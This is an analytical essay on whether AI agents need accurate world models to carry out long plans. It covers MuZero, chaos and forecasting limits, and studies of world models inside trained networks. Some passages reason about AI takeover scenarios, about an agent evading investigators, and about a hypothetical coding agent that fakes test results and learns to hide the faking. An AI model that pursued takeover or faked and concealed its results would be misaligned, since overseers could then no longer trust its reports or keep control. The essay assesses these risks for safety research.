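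Training adjusts all three networks to predict the moves, rewards and outcomes correctly over five imagined steps, but it does not require the hidden states to match the real board. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero's learned rules can differ from the real ones, provided that they help with planning. MuZero also replans at every turn, after observing the result of its last move. It simulates 800 lines of play before each move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

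With this method, MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and set a record across 57 Atari games. In Go, it still matched AlphaZero when both had about a hundred times as long to search as MuZero had during training. AlphaZero searched with a perfect model of the game, so MuZero's model must have been good enough for deep planning in Go.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

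He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) later examined MuZero's model in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained their own versions of MuZero on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the agent would really receive. Predictions were almost perfect for one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily as the predictions extended to five or ten steps. This happened even for the agent's own usual behaviour, so the model was not truly value-equivalent.

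The errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that normally guides the search towards promising actions, so MuZero had to explore all actions equally. They also replaced its estimates of each position's value with random play inside the model, which made the test harsher than normal play. Planning still worked to some extent on the cart task, although much less well than with a perfect model, and it failed completely on the other two. This suggests that MuZero plans well partly because its learned policy keeps the search where its model is accurate.

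*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the imagined boards were accurate for the first few steps and blurry after twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball soon blurred or disappeared. The search also considered impossible positions, including ones where a player had placed a stone on an occupied point or kept playing after the game was over. The predicted winner still remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

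Guei and colleagues think that MuZero copes with these errors because its search averages many predictions. In Go, some predictions were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so the average was closer to the truth. In Pong, the errors tended to be in one direction and averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed too small to matter. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors had accumulated.

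The agents in both studies were much smaller than the original, superhuman MuZero or played simpler games, so its model may have been better than theirs. Still, together the results are good evidence that an agent can choose actions well with a model that becomes inaccurate after a few steps. They count against any version of premise 1 that requires the model to be accurate to the end of a plan.

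MuZero's results are weaker evidence that the same approach would work for a long plan in the outside world. MuZero doesn't need to predict a game of Go to the end, because it has learned a value function that estimates which positions lead to a win. It learned that function by playing an enormous number of complete games, each with a clear result and no lasting harm from losing. An agent trying to take over a country would have no comparable record of earlier attempts, and would have to learn which intermediate positions are promising from other sources, such as history books or experience with smaller projects.

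### What feedback cannot repair

Feedback can make up for an inaccurate model if the task meets four conditions:

- Results appear soon enough, and clearly enough, for the agent to act on them.
- The agent can undo or retry a step that fails.
- Steps that look good over the agent's short lookahead don't lead to serious trouble further on.
- The agent tries enough of the alternatives to find out where its model is wrong.

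These conditions concern the task as well as the agent, so the same agent could succeed at one plan and fail at another of the same length.

If the result of an action takes 50 steps to appear, the agent has no feedback on that result for all 50, however often it looks. With a one-step error of 0.01, its forecast can be off by up to 0.5 by then, compared with 0.05 after 5 steps. A missing signal is worse than a late one, because looking more often never reveals the result. For example, an agent trying to avoid attention may observe the same thing whether nobody has noticed it or investigators are quietly watching.

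After an irreversible step, the signal may arrive promptly and clearly but too late to help. Here u is as large as T. The agent has to predict the result correctly before it acts, or be lucky. If a plan has only one such step and the agent's prediction is 90% reliable, the agent may accept the risk. With twenty such steps at the same reliability, and independent errors, the chance of getting through all of them is about 12%.

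An agent can fall into a trap even if its model is perfectly accurate over a short range. Suppose a van that looks five blocks ahead enters a one-way tunnel because the road is clear. The tunnel comes out twenty blocks later on the far side of a river, with no bridge back. The van's predictions were all correct, but they didn't reach far enough. Other traps have no single fatal step. A van with a limited battery can take one small detour after another, each harmless on its own, until it no longer has enough charge to get home. An agent can use a value function to detect this kind of trap if it has learned the function from trips that ended badly in the same way.

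An agent's model can stay wrong indefinitely about paths the agent never tries. Suppose a van's model shows a permanently locked gate between E and F, although the gate is really open. To get from D to F, the van goes through B and C, which takes four blocks instead of two. Every trip goes as the model predicts, so the van gets no feedback that would correct the error. If the model instead shows a locked gate as open, the van will try the gate, fail to get through and learn that it is locked. Feedback therefore tends to correct a model that is too optimistic about a path but not one that is too pessimistic, unless the agent deliberately explores.

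He and colleagues found a related problem in MuZero. On the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the agent's later, better strategies would perform. An agent could not find those strategies by planning more with such a model. It had to collect new experience and use it to improve the model.

An agent cannot always explore, for instance if it has to learn from a fixed set of records. In a lecture on this problem, Jamieson warns that a policy which departs from the recorded behaviour enters regions where the model could be "catastrophically wrong". Jamieson's preferred remedy is pessimism, in which the agent lowers its estimates wherever it has little data. A pessimistic agent avoids many disasters, but it will also tend to avoid plans unlike anything in its records, such as a takeover.

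An agent might avoid some of these problems by testing each step on a small scale, keeping backups and leaving anything irreversible until last. It could also practise in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, expects a high-fidelity simulator to reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. But a simulator is itself a world model, and the agent would depend on its accuracy for any step it could not also test in the real world. Similarly, to leave irreversible steps until last, the agent must recognise that they are irreversible before taking them.

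## The view that the world is too unpredictable for long strategic plans

Even a simulator with perfect rules would forecast the distant future poorly if small errors in its starting measurements grew quickly enough. Some researchers think that errors grow this way in business and politics, and that no planner could predict events far enough ahead to carry out an intricate strategy lasting years. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue on this basis that an AI system with long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage over people.

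The two computer scientists expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that plans over several years. Their case therefore doesn't depend on AI having a poor model of the world, and they claim only that it is more likely than not to be right.

### The adviser and the chief executive

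In their terms, a goal is short-term if people can judge the finished work on its own merits, as they can with a program, a bridge design or a won game of chess. A long-term goal requires planning over a long period in a complex setting with other agents, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Examples are maximising a company's value over the next decade and taking over the world, which might involve winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

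People who face an AI with long-term goals will have AIs with short-term goals to help them, so Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They argue that people would lose control only if a powerful AI with long-term goals existed and AIs with only short-term goals were so much weaker in several key domains that anyone who relied on them fell badly behind.

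An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend one, but it has to explain its recommendation in terms of something people can measure. If it suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for example, managers can check whether the share is growing. An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy without such an explanation. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that, for many moves. The only justification for the strategy may be an enormous tree of moves, so the firm would have to follow the strategy blindly and would gain nothing by stopping halfway. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

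People who hold this view also expect long strategic plans to be hard to learn. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The AI would finish a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because it could return to the same chess position and try a different move, which is impossible with a real company.

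### Why better measurements buy so little time

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. If an error of size e₀ doubles every T days, then after t days it has grown to

e₀ × 2^(t/T)

A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit L, which happens after

t = T × log₂(L / e₀)

Because the starting error appears only inside the logarithm, reducing it extends the forecast very little. If errors double every two days, a measurement a thousand times more accurate allows about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which adds about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days, and adding a year would take an improvement of about 10⁵⁵.

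The weather is the standard example. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that large simulations of the atmosphere have become steadily better at forecasting a few days ahead, but that after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year. This limit is the weather's predictability horizon, the time beyond which even a very good forecaster does no better than a simple baseline.

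In some systems, better instruments soon stop improving predictions. The research group AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's post, gives an example in *You can't predict a game of pinball*. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Nobody can launch a pinball to within less than an atom's width, so no amount of intelligence would make later bounces predictable.

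Barak and Edelman claim that companies and countries are sensitive to small differences in the way chaotic systems are, though not that they meet the full mathematical definition of chaos. They expect forecasters' errors to grow as they look further ahead, until the errors level off at those of some rule of thumb. Greater intelligence improves forecasts only up to that point, after which a more intelligent forecaster does no better than anyone else who knows the rule.

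AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) partly accepts this view, but points out that finding a good rule of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use it, can take a lot of skill. Even if extra intelligence helps less over long horizons, doing as well as possible may still require just as much of it. According to the same page, people aided by narrow AI probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because people are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

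How far ahead something can be predicted also varies enormously. Errors in predicting a chaotic network of neurons typically grow large within seconds, whereas any chaos in the Earth's mantle probably takes at least 100,000 years to matter. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) notes that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. A plan that depends on an official still wanting to keep the job next year is much more likely to work than one that depends on the official's mood on a particular afternoon, which can't be predicted that far ahead.

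Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI says one sentence that sets off a precise chain of events months later. It is weaker against ordinary persuasion, because a persuader can respond to each answer, or address a million people with only a rough idea of how many will agree.

### Swedish test scores

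Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions. As evidence, they use Swedish men's average scores on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues broke down by occupation.

| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
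| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders score lower than the professionals but earn more. The essay argues that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

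The table shows that companies and voters don't choose leaders by intelligence alone, but extra intelligence could still be very useful to a leader. Suppose ten independent traits, including intelligence and charm, matter equally for running a company, and chief executives are the top 1% on the total. Their average intelligence would be only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for large Swedish companies, even though each of them would do better with more intelligence. AI Impacts similarly notes that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful skills would also explain the data.

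Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. That assumes cleverer candidates are available and no worse in other respects. The table also shows scores rising with company size, which points the other way, since running a larger company presumably involves longer plans and more people. But the scores compare humans with one another, so they are poor evidence about an AI far outside the human range and give the argument from unpredictability little support.

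### Planning without seeing the end

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos would limit what a superintelligent AI could do, but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. One reason is that a planner who can revise a plan along the way doesn't need to foresee how it will end. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, although they would have to adjust what they did every day. Similarly, an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues more generally that agents with more control over outcomes have less need for accurate long-range forecasts.

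An agent can also pursue things that are useful in most possible futures, such as money. Commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay added that chaos theory's most discouraging results concern systems that stay within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology can keep growing for centuries, so a planner can aim for more of both without predicting the details. But people can do this too, so an AI would gain an advantage only by carrying out the individual steps better.

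Small advantages of that kind could add up. Suppose two companies start at the same size, neither can plan more than a week ahead, and one gains 1% on the other every week. After five years it would be about 13 times as large as the other. Such a steady gain is unlikely, because the slower company might copy its rival or a regulator might step in. Still, the faster company never needs a strategy that gives up something valuable now for a much later gain. Whether an all-AI company would have this advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers depends on how much human involvement, such as approving decisions, slows the second company down.

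Unpredictability also affects both sides of a conflict. If neither side can predict more than six months ahead, the outcome depends on who does better within six months, which is where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest. They answer that people will have their own strong short-term AIs and can use them to secure software and monitor other AIs. Commenters objected that if AI systems commonly had their own goals, the ones defending people might join the other side. The main question is then whether people can trust their AIs, which has little to do with how unpredictable the world is.

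Another objection is that it may be hard to keep an AI's goals short-term. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on how well its software performs in the first hour, and finds out months later that the agent faked some of the results. If the company then uses those cases as examples of what not to do, the agent may learn to stop faking results, or it may learn to fake them only in ways that nobody will ever discover, which is a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman argue that a long-term goal will emerge reliably from short-term training only if it is connected to what the training rewards. The goal of never being discovered is connected to the rewards in this example, because the company's later discoveries have become part of the training.

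An AI with no advantage in long-term strategy could instead choose a short plan that uses what it does best, such as hacking, and some disasters might require no strategic foresight at all. Barak and Edelman accept that short-term AIs could pose many risks. Their argument is strongest against the scenario in which an AI defeats humanity through an intricate plan that only it can understand, and much weaker against one in which the AI wins by being faster and more capable at each step.

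### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more recent argument for caution about long projects, one that doesn't rely on chaos. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In the first results from their tests of long, messy tasks, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

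This resembles the distinction between short-term and long-term goals, but the two differ in an important case. Barak and Edelman list a scientific paper among the short-term products because readers can judge it once it is finished. If agents fail at writing papers, a more likely reason than the world's unpredictability is that good research is hard to grade automatically, which leaves developers less to train on. Better training might remove that obstacle, but no training could let an agent forecast the weather a year further ahead.

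By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away earlier in the year. After considering what AI's progress in verifiable domains implied for AI research, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Automated research would then produce AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all office work, because current models still lack some basic learning abilities.

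Others who take the possibility seriously disagree about the timing. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at making products that others can check, and a proof is one, so progress in mathematics doesn't by itself refute them. Patel's forecast is also compatible with a limit on foresight. An AI could equal the best human strategist and still be unable to predict an election ten years away. Its main advantages over the human would be its speed and the number of copies that could work at once, and neither requires seeing further ahead. The forecast conflicts more directly with the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because it requires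 success in verifiable domains to carry over to AI research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

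## How coherent the world models inside trained networks are

Researchers can test the sceptical argument's second premise, that AI systems have no accurate global model, on trained networks. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues set the terms of this dispute by showing that a network can get nearly full marks on the usual checks even when its world model is badly incoherent. The taxi networks in the study gave good directions that implied an impossible map of Manhattan. Other researchers have found accurate representations of game boards and maps inside similar networks, including one of the taxi networks, so the dispute is now partly about whether a network uses the model it contains.

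### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A common check is to give a network the beginning of a game or route and see whether its preferred next move is legal. This is a reasonable check because Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the rules of a world if it perfectly separates legal from illegal next moves after every possible history. But a network can score almost perfectly on the check without learning anything about the state of the world.

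Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

The same thing can happen in the six-corner town. Corners A and D each have only one street out, and it leads east. A van that couldn't tell A and D apart would name a legal first move from either. Its mistake would show up only on the second move, because "east, then south" is possible from A but not from D.

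### Tests of compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. Their compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The van with fragmented rules fails this test at corner E, because its rules let it continue east only if it came from D.

The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states, such as A and D. Some continuations are possible after only one of the histories. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network correctly allows after one history and not the other. Precision is the share of the differences implied by the network that are real. A coherent network has to do well on both this test and the compression test. The random Connect 4 program allows everything after every history, so it would get a perfect score for compression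 but zero for distinction recall.

Networks produce probabilities, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. For each compression test, they generate 30 continuations from the network after the first history and check whether the network also allows them after the second. If it disallows any of them, the pair of histories fails. This test is strict, because about 45% of pairs would fail if each continuation had an independent 2% chance of failing.

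### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained the three taxi networks on routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first network learned from the shortest routes for several million real taxi rides. The second learned from routes computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, so the best route for a trip could vary. The third learned from routes that wandered at random. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without seeing the map.

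| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | ~100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | ~100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On trips not in its training data, the shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time. But its compression score was 0.10, meaning that for nine out of ten states, it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. The strictness of the test explains little of this low score, which rose only to 0.14 when Vafa and colleagues used 10 continuations instead of 30.

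The random-walk network's score depends much more on how the test is set up. It passed every compression test when the continuations were a single move long, so its failures came from later moves. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised its compression score to 0.79 and left its distinction scores close to perfect. Lowering it further, to 0.0001%, raised compression to 0.99 but cut distinction recall to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. That is true by the standard of full recovery, but the random-walk network comes closer to full recovery than its compression score of 0.50 suggests.

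To draw the map implied by this network, Vafa and colleagues had it generate 6,400 routes and fitted streets to them. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when a route could not be followed without one. The resulting map contained the impossible streets and flyovers. A network with an accurate map might have produced these through a few random errors, so the researchers also inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random.

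### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then let each network choose the taxi's turns but sometimes replaced its choice with another legal turn. They added the new turn to the route so far, so the network had all the information it needed to work out where the taxi was. The taxi could always still reach its destination.

With 1% of turns replaced at random, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 0.99 to 0.69. With 10% replaced, it fell to 0.08. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at the 1% rate only about a third of rides would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, so a single unexpected turn was probably enough to make a route invalid in most cases. This limits how much feedback can help, because an agent may observe exactly what has happened and still go wrong when none of its rules fit the situation.

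The random-walk network was far more robust to having its turns replaced. It still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random, and 51% of the time when each replacement was the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Incoherence therefore impaired this network much less than the other two, even though it scored only 50% for compression.

### Expert games and random games

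Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, a board game in which each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They tested one network trained on championship games and another trained on random legal games. The championship network scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random ones, the championship network completed a legal game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the random-game network.

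One explanation is that experts make only good moves. A network trained on expert games can predict those moves without learning which others are legal, and it gets few examples of what follows a strange move. The steering program that learned from an expert driver had the same weakness. Random play covers many more situations.

The networks also trained on different amounts of data, which complicates the comparison. The championship network trained on about 140,000 games and the random-game network on 20 million. The random-walk taxi network had about 39 times as much data as the shortest-path one and was also much larger. But the network trained on routes with delays was as large as the random-walk network and had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, yet its compression score was no better than the shortest-path network's. Variety in the training data therefore seems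 to matter apart from the amount of data and the size of the network.

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found much the same with a language model. They trained versions of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write plans for problems such as stacking blocks in a given order. Some versions learned from efficient plans and others from random sequences of legal actions. Random sequences that covered many states generally led to better world models, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

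Ordinary language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for a purpose, which resembles the expert records more than the random ones. Their world models may therefore have gaps around actions that no sensible person would take or describe. But their training text is far more varied than a set of taxi routes, so the comparison is loose.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. Two different lists of statements can leave the same set, and a coherent model should then treat the same further statements as possible after either list.

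| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough statements to fix the arrangement, but it usually failed the compression test. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40 for compression, but their table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. The tests were also lenient, because each used only five continuations.

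All of these models are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the compression and distinction tests on language models from 2025 or 2026. Current models would probably do much better on a puzzle with only six arrangements, so these results are weak evidence of how coherent today's systems are. But they do show that a language model can reliably solve a kind of problem without treating equivalent situations alike.

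### Orbits without gravity

A network might have learned the right principles even if its predictions are inconsistent. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such principles by adapting trained networks to new tasks. They reasoned that a network with the right world model should generalise from a few examples as that world model implies.

They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it could predict the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between each planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force depends on the two masses and on the distance r between them:

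F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find out what law the network's answers followed, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. When they replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

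It could be unfair to expect this network to learn about forces, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Each planet therefore followed a fixed ellipse, and Kepler could predict such orbits from geometry before Newton explained them. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so representing mass would have done little to help the network predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave the network two true forces from every system in the test, so only the distance still varied within each system. The network failed, and it failed again in another version that used pairs of bodies with similar masses.

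The network therefore has a more serious version of the problem with the van that tracked only how many blocks were left to corner F. The network had learned enough for its original task, but very little that carried over to a related one. An agent like this could follow a plan that needed only good forecasts of orbits, but not one that involved changing those orbits.

The same paper includes a small test of three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440 without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training text, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, which makes it limited evidence,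 and stronger models have since replaced all three.

### The board inside the Othello network

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the same Othello networks. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained them on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. The top choice of the network trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% in games that began with that move.

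They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a network with random settings. To check whether the network used this information, they altered the activations so that the probe read one disc as black instead of white. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Measured against that board, the new predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. This worked even for boards that could never arise in legal play, where the new predictions averaged 0.06 errors.

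These probes had two layers, and simpler linear ones had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, while the earlier probes had been trained to identify black and white discs. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for "black" and "white". Researchers can therefore miss a good world model by testing for categories the network doesn't use, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network has none.

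### Separate rules or one model

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This doesn't fit the simple picture of a network that works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it. Simpler rules may be enough late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Yet altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these positions. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, only one of which uses the board.

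In 2024, researchers who analyzed the random-game network concluded that it probably works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area, rather than one compact procedure. Individual rules can be wrong, but others then outweigh them. Vafa and colleagues cite this interpretation in support of their 2025 results. They trained an Othello network further to write out the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves, so it had recovered only as much of the board as its original task required.

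This is good evidence about how the network computes the board, but it doesn't show that the network's model of the board is incoherent. Nanda and colleagues note that a network of this kind can't update the board one move at a time through a whole game, because that would take as many layers as there are moves. A game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so it must compute much of the board in parallel, and separate rules are a natural way to do that. Coherence depends on whether the rules produce the same board regardless of which sequence of moves led to it. For the random-game network they nearly always do, as its compression score of 0.98 shows.

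Even the 2025 results give some evidence that a network can learn a usable representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to judge which colour had more discs. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reached 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict Othello moves and 75% if it had not. What it learned from predicting moves therefore helped it answer a new question about the board, even though its predictions from small samples didn't consistently reflect the board position.

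### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The Othello and taxi networks only continue sequences, so they are not agents in the full sense. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues studied agents that had to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses. The agents could sense only their own movement. They learned by trial and reward, and nothing in their design favoured building maps.

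The agents reached the goal 95% of the time, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent finish a trip and then copied its memory into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and avoided the first one's detours. Its routes were 85% as efficient as the shortest possible routes, compared with 63% for the first agent. The copied memory accounted for 13 points of that 22-point gain, and the second agent's own training accounted for the rest. The memory worked equally well for the return trip, which a simple list of turns would not explain.

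The maps were rough. When Wijmans and colleagues trained another network to draw floor plans from the agents' memories, the drawings overlapped with the true plans by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained agent. The agents also forgot detours that had not helped them reach the goal. The maps were still accurate enough for a second agent to take shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited.

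Agents built such maps only when the task gave them a reason to. One agent, trained in a single house with fixed coordinates, memorised the best routes there and succeeded every time in that house, but never in a new one. Wijmans and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents that could see. They suggest that vision lets an agent use simpler strategies. This is close to Brooks's view that a robot that can look at its surroundings has little need to remember them. If so, an agent with constant, detailed information about its surroundings may be very capable despite having a poor global model.

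### A good map and a lost driver

The strongest challenge to the original taxi result came in September 2026. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of the random-walk network and found what they call a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there, and for 99.4% they recovered the exact set of legal moves. The evidence for the links between intersections was a little weaker. When they activated the network's representation of an intersection and supplied a move, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

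The network used this map. Beckmann and colleagues changed its recorded position to a place beside the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move was the one that led from the new position to the destination in at least one trial. A separate part of the network represented the direction of the destination. Without that part, the network still made legal moves but could rarely reach distant goals.

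They attribute the network's illegal moves to losing track of its position on the map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns and the network can recover by using its earlier positions. Other errors produce a move that would be legal only at a different intersection. In those cases, removing the interference in the position signal eliminated about 80% of the probability the network gave to illegal moves.

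The same explanation accounts for much of the compression result. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. It stopped representing its location correctly later, during the continuation. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still almost always represented both starting positions correctly. A low compression score is therefore poor evidence that this network represented one intersection as two.

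Nobody has shown that the other taxi networks, which were trained on shortest routes, contain a map as good as the random-walk network's. They had much lower distinction scores and failed after far fewer detours. The random-walk network is still unreliable despite its faithful map, because it can lose track of its position. But this problem may be easier to fix than a fragmented map, since a better way of tracking position could improve every route at once.

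Other work also finds gaps between what a network represents and what it does. Some of the planning models that Emami and colleagues trained gave similar probabilities to valid and invalid actions, even though a probe on the models' activations could distinguish the two. By contrast, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its choice of move in some positions. This is closer to a world model in the strong sense, because the network uses information about what could happen next. However, opponents can still find positions that strong game-playing networks misjudge.

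Premise 2 is therefore too sweeping for trained networks in general. Some have accurate models of small, closed worlds and use them, while others do their usual job well with models that fail after one unexpected turn. Neither result carries over directly to a language model's representation of governments or laboratories, because there is no complete list of their states to test it against. The taxi network's failures are still relevant to long plans, because its ability to track its position declined most sharply when it had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up only 0.1% of its training. An agent partway through a long and unprecedented plan would often be in a similar situation, and could lose track of where it was even with an accurate model of the world.

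## How well feedback makes up for a wrong model in today's AI agents

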